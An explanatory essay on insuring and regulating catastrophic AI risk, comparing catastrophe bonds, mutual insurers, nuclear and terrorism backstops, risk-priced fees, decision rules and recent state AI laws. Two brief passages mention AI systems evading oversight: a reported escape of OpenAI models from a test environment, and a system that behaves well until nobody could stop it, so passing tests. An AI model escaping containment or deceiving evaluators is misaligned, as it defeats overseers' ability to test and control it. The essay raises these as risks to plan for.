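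The article suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors could equally be deterred by the uncertainty or by an unclear definition of the disaster. A court ruling on damages is a clear trigger for payout but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, can be confirmed sooner but may not match the harm. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids disputes over blame, but makes the payout depend less on each developer's own safety.

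The price is even less informative about severity. A bond that loses everything in a $1 billion accident also loses everything in a $1 trillion one, so its coupon reflects only the chance of passing the trigger.

### The case against regulation by insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could compare AI developers' safety, given how poorly insurers have compared firms' cybersecurity. Trout agrees that almost all the expertise is inside the AI industry, and says a government agency would have the same problem. Engineers on loan from developers could help a mutual, but they would be assessing their own employers or their employers' rivals. Even with their help, a mutual might not find the precautions that work, because the developers may not know them either.

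Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. A liability insurer might advise a developer to keep fewer written records of its safety concerns, which would make negligence harder to prove. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and notes that cyber insurers have sometimes done similar things. The tactic would be less useful under strict liability, because victims would not need to prove negligence.

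Under negligence law, a mutual that covered the whole industry would have a further reason to prefer weak standards, because courts tend to judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. If the mutual paid for research that improved that practice, every member that fell behind would become easier to sue. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring the worst members up to the existing standard, but perhaps not to raise it.

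Both of Trout's answers rely on strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, if what they pay to insure against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth. This objection seems most relevant to everyday harms, where customers would probably pay for developers' liability through higher prices. It is less persuasive for a catastrophe, because bystanders who never bought the product would suffer much of the harm.

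Price competition is a stronger objection to the broad mandate than to the narrow one. Insurers competing for the same customers may cut prices and ask fewer questions, especially in years without claims. A single mutual would have no rival to undercut it, though its members would still want low premiums.

Critics also worry that private rules will displace public ones. If insurers inspect AI developers, legislators may see less need to pay for government experts, leaving nobody able to check the insurers' work. Trout replies that private and public rules can support each other, as when insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Allen describes a similar arrangement for buildings, in which governments adopt model safety codes and insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them. In both cases the government made the rules compulsory, and insurers could learn from decades of crashes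 and fires which precautions worked.

Weil worries about the opposite, that new safety regulations could lead judges to dismiss lawsuits. Any such regulations should state that they leave liability in place, because regulators don't yet know which precautions would make advanced AI safe and companies are better placed to find out.

California has moved away from liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have addressed developers' liability for harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards and limits financial penalties to $1 million. New York City's council took up developer liability in September 2026, in a package that also includes whistleblower rewards, outside reviews and human "kill switches", according to Beinsure's *NYC lawmakers proposes AI whistleblower rewards and developer liability* (2026). Beinsure's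 summary does not mention compulsory insurance.

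## What can governments do about losses no market will price?

When insurers refuse to cover a large loss, a government can promise to pay the part that nobody else can afford, or arrange for someone else to pay it. It can also require companies to take precautions without first pricing the risk. The United States has done both with nuclear power since the 1950s.

### Three tiers for a nuclear accident

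Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear reactors. The act limited what they could owe after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme now works.

A reactor's owner must first buy $500 million of liability cover for each site, the most that private insurers sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. A 5% surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million, which brings the industry's maximum liability for one accident, including the initial cover, to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to give the victims more, and the act does not specify a source for that money.

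Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million and reactor owners owe $100 million per reactor. The law caps owners' payments at $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait over four years for the full amount. If the damage were $90 billion, the scheme would pay $16.3 billion and the other $73.7 billion would depend on Congress. According to press reports, the Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $90 billion, but it involved three reactors, and the US limit for three would be about $47.8 billion.

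In return for the cap, owners take on all liability for harm to the public up to that limit, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences.

No US accident has yet used up the first tier. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. That is 0.22% of the limit, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted Trout for AI cover. The owners pay nothing in advance for the second tier or for the cap.

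Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of the worst accidents. Its value depends on how likely those accidents are, which nobody can agree on. If each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of a $90 billion accident, the cap saves its owner about $740,000 a year in expected damages, which is less than the premium. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cap saves the owner $7.4 million a year.

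Trout defends a cap on AI developers' liability because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap set well above a developer's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does now. Trout also doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would make them build less instead. Building less would be a drawback if AI's benefits to the public are large, but some people worried about AI would welcome it.

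### The terrorism backstop

The US terrorism programme is closer to ordinary reinsurance. Congress created it in 2002, after insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and it requires them to offer that cover in most kinds of commercial property and casualty insurance. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out its terms.

The Treasury secretary must first certify that an attack was terrorism. The government pays nothing unless insured losses across the industry exceed a trigger of $200 million in a year. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the programme covers. Above that, the government pays 80% of losses and the insurer 20%. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything for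 further losses.

Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion in those premiums and an attack costs it $1.4 billion. The insurer pays the first $400 million. Of the remaining $1 billion, the government pays $800 million and the insurer $200 million.

The government charges nothing in advance but can recover its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies. In 2026 it must do so if the industry's own payments total less than $58.7 billion. If insured losses were $30 billion and the government paid $10 billion of them, the Treasury would have to collect $14 billion, or 140% of what the government paid. Every policyholder in the covered lines would pay the surcharge, including businesses that had declined terrorism cover.

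The programme has never paid a claim. Insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, a little more than the $59 billion (in 2024 dollars) that the September 11 attacks cost them. An amendment proposed in the House of Representatives in 2026 would have cut the government's share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million, and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee. A House committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2, according to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

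The programme expires on 31 December 2027. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reports that the Senate voted in September to extend it to 2034. The House had passed a different extension in June, so the chambers still had to agree on one version.

The programme would not help with most AI disasters. An attack can be certified only if people carried it out to coerce the public or influence the government, which rules out accidents and AI systems acting on their own. The programme might not even cover losses from a terrorist's use of AI. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, so a policy that excludes all AI losses could presumably exclude those caused by terrorists too. Hermann describes similar doubts about cyberterrorism. GAO concluded in 2025 that many cyberattacks might not qualify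 for certification, and that any federal cover for them might need a separate programme.

### Who pays for the next dollar of damage

| | Price-Anderson | Terrorism programme |
|---|---|---|
| First payer | Private insurers, up to $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its premiums |
| Next payer | All reactor owners equally | Government 80%, insurer 20% |
| Limit | About $16.3 billion per accident | $100 billion a year |
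| Charge in advance for the upper layer | None | None |
| Charge afterwards | Up to $165.9 million per reactor | Surcharge on commercial policies |
| Losses above the limit | Congress decides | Insurers and government owe nothing more |

Both schemes create moral hazard, because whoever could prevent the loss pays only a small part of it. Once the damage from a nuclear accident passes $500 million, the owner of a single reactor pays about one cent of each further dollar, and nothing above the cap. An insurer in the terrorism programme pays 20 cents of each dollar above its deductible, so it has some reason not to insure too many buildings in one district, but less than it would have if the government paid nothing.

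Building owners have even less reason to invest in protection. After an attack, they would pay the same surcharge whether or not they had installed barriers, and some insurers include terrorism cover at no extra charge, so they have no terrorism premium to discount. For this reason, GAO advised that a federal scheme for cyberterrorism should include security requirements or incentives.

The nuclear scheme has other protections. An owner whose reactor melts down loses a very expensive plant, and every owner could have to pay for another owner's mistake. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members. Trout recounts that the institute once got a power company's two top executives dismissed by showing the company's board and the regulator the warnings the two had ignored.

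An AI version of the second tier would have far fewer members. With five developers, each would have to owe about $3.2 billion to match what the nuclear industry can raise from 95 reactors. The leading companies could probably afford that, but the full $16.3 billion would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion disaster.

### A fee for harm nobody can insure

Both programmes collect for the upper layer only after a disaster, when the company responsible may be bankrupt. Trout proposed in 2024 that the government charge AI developers beforehand, in proportion to the risk. Trout argues that governments are already exposed to these losses because they cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without help.

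Developers would have to join if they trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power, with the amount adjusted for the efficiency of their methods. They would pay a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover the harm that private insurers could not. Suppose a developer trains one such model a year, with a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. An accurate fee would be $1 billion. The precaution in the earlier examples costs $300 million a year and halves the risk. It would save the developer $500 million a year in fees, so it would be worth taking.

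A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster. The probabilities would come from a yearly survey of experts, including the developers' own. Trout wants to reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It asks experts for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a higher score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

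score = log (actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of experts say that the chance of a disaster is above 0.1%, but the group had predicted that only 15% would. The answer "above 0.1%" then scores log 2, or about 0.69. If 50% say the chance is below 0.01%, but the group had predicted 65%, that answer scores −0.26. The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to share that view than the rest of the group expects, and so will expect "high" to be more common than the group predicts.

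Developers would still gain from understating their own risk, since that would lower their fees. Trout suggests either making the rewards for honesty much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Ignoring those answers would give each developer a reason to overstate risk, because high estimates would raise its rivals' fees. Trout therefore suggests having independent experts far outnumber developers and fining anyone who colludes.

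Even an honest survey may be wrong, because the scoring rule compares experts with one another and there is no record of AI disasters to check their answers against. The sceptics and the worried forecasters discussed earlier presumably answered honestly, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 167.

The fee is hard to set when the possible loss is extinction. At $10 million a life, the figure used earlier, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Even with the sceptics' estimate of a one in 64,000 chance a year, fees for the whole industry would total $1.25 trillion a year. With the worried group's estimate, they would total about $230 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Charging the full amount would in effect ban frontier AI, so a government would have to choose a lower fee on some other grounds.

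How the fee varies between companies matters too. Trout criticizes the government's old practice of charging for nuclear indemnities at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's power output, which rewarded owners only for building smaller reactors. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and a survey that covered nothing else would repeat the mistake. Two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same, however carefully they tested them. To reward the precaution in the example, the survey would need to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need to know about them.

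Trout would return much of the money as funding for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions under a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If a single developer gives $5 million, the project receives only that $5 million. The formula favours research useful to the whole industry, which each company would otherwise prefer its rivals to pay for. A company could also draw more government money by secretly splitting its contribution among several names, so Trout calls for protections against fraud.

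The research funding would not cancel the incentive to be careful, as long as each developer's share did not depend on the fee it paid. But money spent on research would not be available to victims, so after a disaster the government would have to borrow or raise taxes to keep its promise.

### Planning for one chosen accident

Regulators can avoid some of these calculations by setting safety rules. Early nuclear regulators could not estimate the chance of a meltdown, so they chose a set of severe accidents, called design-basis accidents, and required every reactor to survive them. The best known is a complete break in the cooling system's largest pipe. The owner must show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel's metal casing below 2,200°F even if one piece of safety equipment also failed.

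An inspector can check a rule like this without knowing how often large pipes break. The owner cannot argue that the accident is too unlikely to prepare for. Engineers who disagree about its probability can still agree on whether the pumps are big enough.

The weakness of this approach is that planners may prepare for the wrong accident. Three Mile Island lost coolant through a valve that stuck open, not through a large broken pipe, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Four years earlier, the Rasmussen report had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns. At Fukushima, the owner had prepared for a tsunami of about six metres, but the one that came was about 14 metres high. US regulators then ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could help regardless of what caused a failure.

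A similar AI rule might require a developer to keep a model contained during testing even if one barrier fails. Such an accident is realistic, since OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026. But nuclear engineers knew which pipe was the largest, while nobody has a comparable way to identify the worst failure of an AI system.

### Maximum probable loss

US rules for rocket launches use probability only to decide which accidents to ignore. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration works out the maximum probable loss, the greatest damage it can reasonably expect. For harm to the public, the agency counts any loss with at least a one-in-10-million chance of happening. For government property and staff involved in the launch, the cut-off is one in 100,000.

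Suppose the agency's models give a one-in-10-million chance that a launch will do at least $80 million of damage to the public, and a one-in-a-billion chance that it will do at least $2 billion. The company must then buy $80 million of liability cover, regardless of the larger possible loss.

By law, the agency cannot require more than $500 million of this cover. The law also provides for the government to pay claims above the required amount, up to a second limit, but only if Congress votes the money. The company is liable again for claims above the second limit.

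An agency needs less evidence to apply a cut-off than to set a price. It does not need to know whether the $2 billion accident has a one-in-a-billion or a one-in-50-million chance, because it would ignore the accident either way. Most experts' estimates for AI catastrophe are far above such a cut-off, though. The sceptics' estimate of one in 64,000 a year is more than 150 times as high as one in 10 million, so the same rule would count the $1 trillion disaster whether the sceptics or the worried forecasters were right. The $500 million ceiling would then set the amount of cover. To require more, a government would have to raise the ceiling, and insurers might not sell the extra cover.

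The launch rule also relies on models of where debris would fall and how many people live there, and these models can be crude. GAO pointed out in 2012 that the agency still valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988.

### How likely must a disaster be?

Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a precaution and asks how likely a disaster would have to be to justify it. The White House budget office recommends the method to US agencies when they cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. The simple threshold given earlier, C / L, assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only a fraction f, then

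break-even probability = C / (f × L)

Suppose a law required five AI developers to pay for yearly safety audits at $20 million each, or $100 million in total. The disaster it was meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion.

| Share of the risk that audits remove | Yearly chance at which they break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |

Someone who puts the chance at one in 610, the yearly equivalent of the median AI expert's estimate for a much larger disaster, should support the audits if they remove 10% of the risk and oppose them if they remove 1%. At that probability, the decision depends on how much auditors would find, which people can test, for instance by planting faults in a model and counting how many the auditors catch. A firm sceptic who puts the chance at one in 64,000 would oppose the law on these figures even if audits removed the whole risk.

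The method can also reveal excessive spending. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 that the extra $75 billion a year the United States was spending on homeland security would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010.

That result depended on choosing a fairly small attack, and analysts can also choose the size of the harm when they assess AI laws. If the audits reduced the risk of extinction by 1%, and extinction cost $80 quadrillion, they would break even if the annual chance of extinction were one in eight million. Officials can therefore cite extinction to justify the law or a $1 billion accident to oppose it.

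### Choosing without any probabilities

Decision theorists have also proposed rules that don't use probabilities. The table gives invented costs to society, in billions of dollars, for three policies if AI turns out to be safe, dangerous in a way that required safeguards would stop, or dangerous in a way that they would mostly miss. The cost of a halt is the benefit people lose by not having the technology.

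| Policy | AI is safe | Safeguards would work | Safeguards would mostly fail | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Required safeguards | 20 | 50 | 900 | 900 | 300 |
| Halt development | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Under *maximin*, a government chooses the policy with the least bad worst case. That is the halt, even if everyone thinks AI is almost certainly safe. If we rule out the middle column and compare average costs, a halt beats safeguards only if the safeguards have more than about a 66% chance of failing. A government that follows maximin therefore acts as though it were very pessimistic, without having to defend that view.

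*Minimax regret*, a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the same circumstances. If safeguards would mostly fail, requiring them costs $900 billion and a halt costs $600 billion, so requiring them has a regret of $300 billion. That is the largest regret for safeguards, and every other policy has a higher one, so the rule selects safeguards. But adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose a fourth option cost $100 billion if safeguards would mostly fail and $2 trillion otherwise. The largest regret for safeguards would rise to $800 billion, and the rule would select the halt, whose largest regret is $600 billion.

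In *robust decision-making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well across many possible futures. They usually test each policy in thousands of simulated futures, find out where it fails, and redesign it. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it costs at most $100 billion more than the best policy in each case. Safeguards meet this standard in the first two columns but not in the third. An analyst might then add a condition that development stops if tests show the safeguards failing. If this version cost $30 billion, $60 billion and $650 billion in the three cases, it would meet the standard in all of them. An analyst using maximin would still choose the outright halt, because its worst-case cost is $600 billion rather than $650 billion.

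The redesigned policy looks best to me of the four only on the assumption that tests reveal the failure in time.

An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would pass those tests, and the cost would return to about $900 billion. All three rules also require some judgement about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If the table had a fourth column in which another country caused a $1 trillion disaster whatever the government did, every policy would have the same worst case and maximin could not rank them.

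### What the AI statutes require

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers without settling any of these questions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

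New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

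These three laws require developers to plan, report or submit to an audit, but none creates a fund for victims. If a developer complied with all three and still caused a $1 trillion disaster, its victims would depend on its assets, its insurance and any aid Congress approved.

The laws also leave most safety decisions to the developers. A nuclear regulator chooses the accident that a reactor must survive, but under SB 53 a developer writes its own plan and can be fined for not following it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less in the plan. The fines are also small, since $1 million is a third of 1% of what the precaution in the earlier examples costs each year.

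The incident reports may matter more than the fines. They could give insurers a record of near misses like the one that exists for reactors, and audits could give insurers an independent check on what developers say about their safeguards. For this to work, the states would have to share enough detail with insurers and researchers, and developers would have to recognise incidents when they happen.

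### Arbitrary or too costly

Any rule that sets a threshold without pricing the risk will treat similar cases differently. A US reactor that generates 100 megawatts must carry $500 million of liability cover and join the second tier of Price-Anderson. The Congressional Research Service notes that a planned plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, 462 megawatts in all, would need at most $74 million of cover and would owe nothing to the second tier, because each reactor is below 100 megawatts. In New York, an AI developer with $490 million of revenue is exempt from duties that apply to one with $510 million, even if the smaller developer's model is more dangerous.

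When nobody knows the odds, an insurance price can be as arbitrary as a legal threshold. In the earlier pricing example, two premiums for the same catastrophe differed by $10 million entirely because of the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. A legal threshold at least has the advantage that the public can read it and argue about it.

The complaint about cost is harder to answer. Not building a reactor avoids the risk of a meltdown, but a coal plant may run in its place and pollute the air every day. Strict AI rules could likewise delay medicines or defences against cyberattacks, and those losses would be harder to see than an accident. Large companies can also afford audits and reports more easily than small ones, which is one reason to limit the rules to developers above a certain size.

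US nuclear regulators are now loosening their rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make sweeping reforms by the end of 2026, and made it government policy to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a 339-page proposal that would change earthquake requirements, allow more flexible control-room staffing, and reduce reporting of non-emergency events. The commission says it can do this without compromising public safety.

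Some of the old requirements may well have cost more than they were worth, and the commission has evidence from decades of operation to judge which ones. But cutting back on reports of minor events carries a particular risk, because those reports are part of that evidence. AI regulators have no comparable record, so they are more likely both to demand useless precautions and to miss necessary ones.
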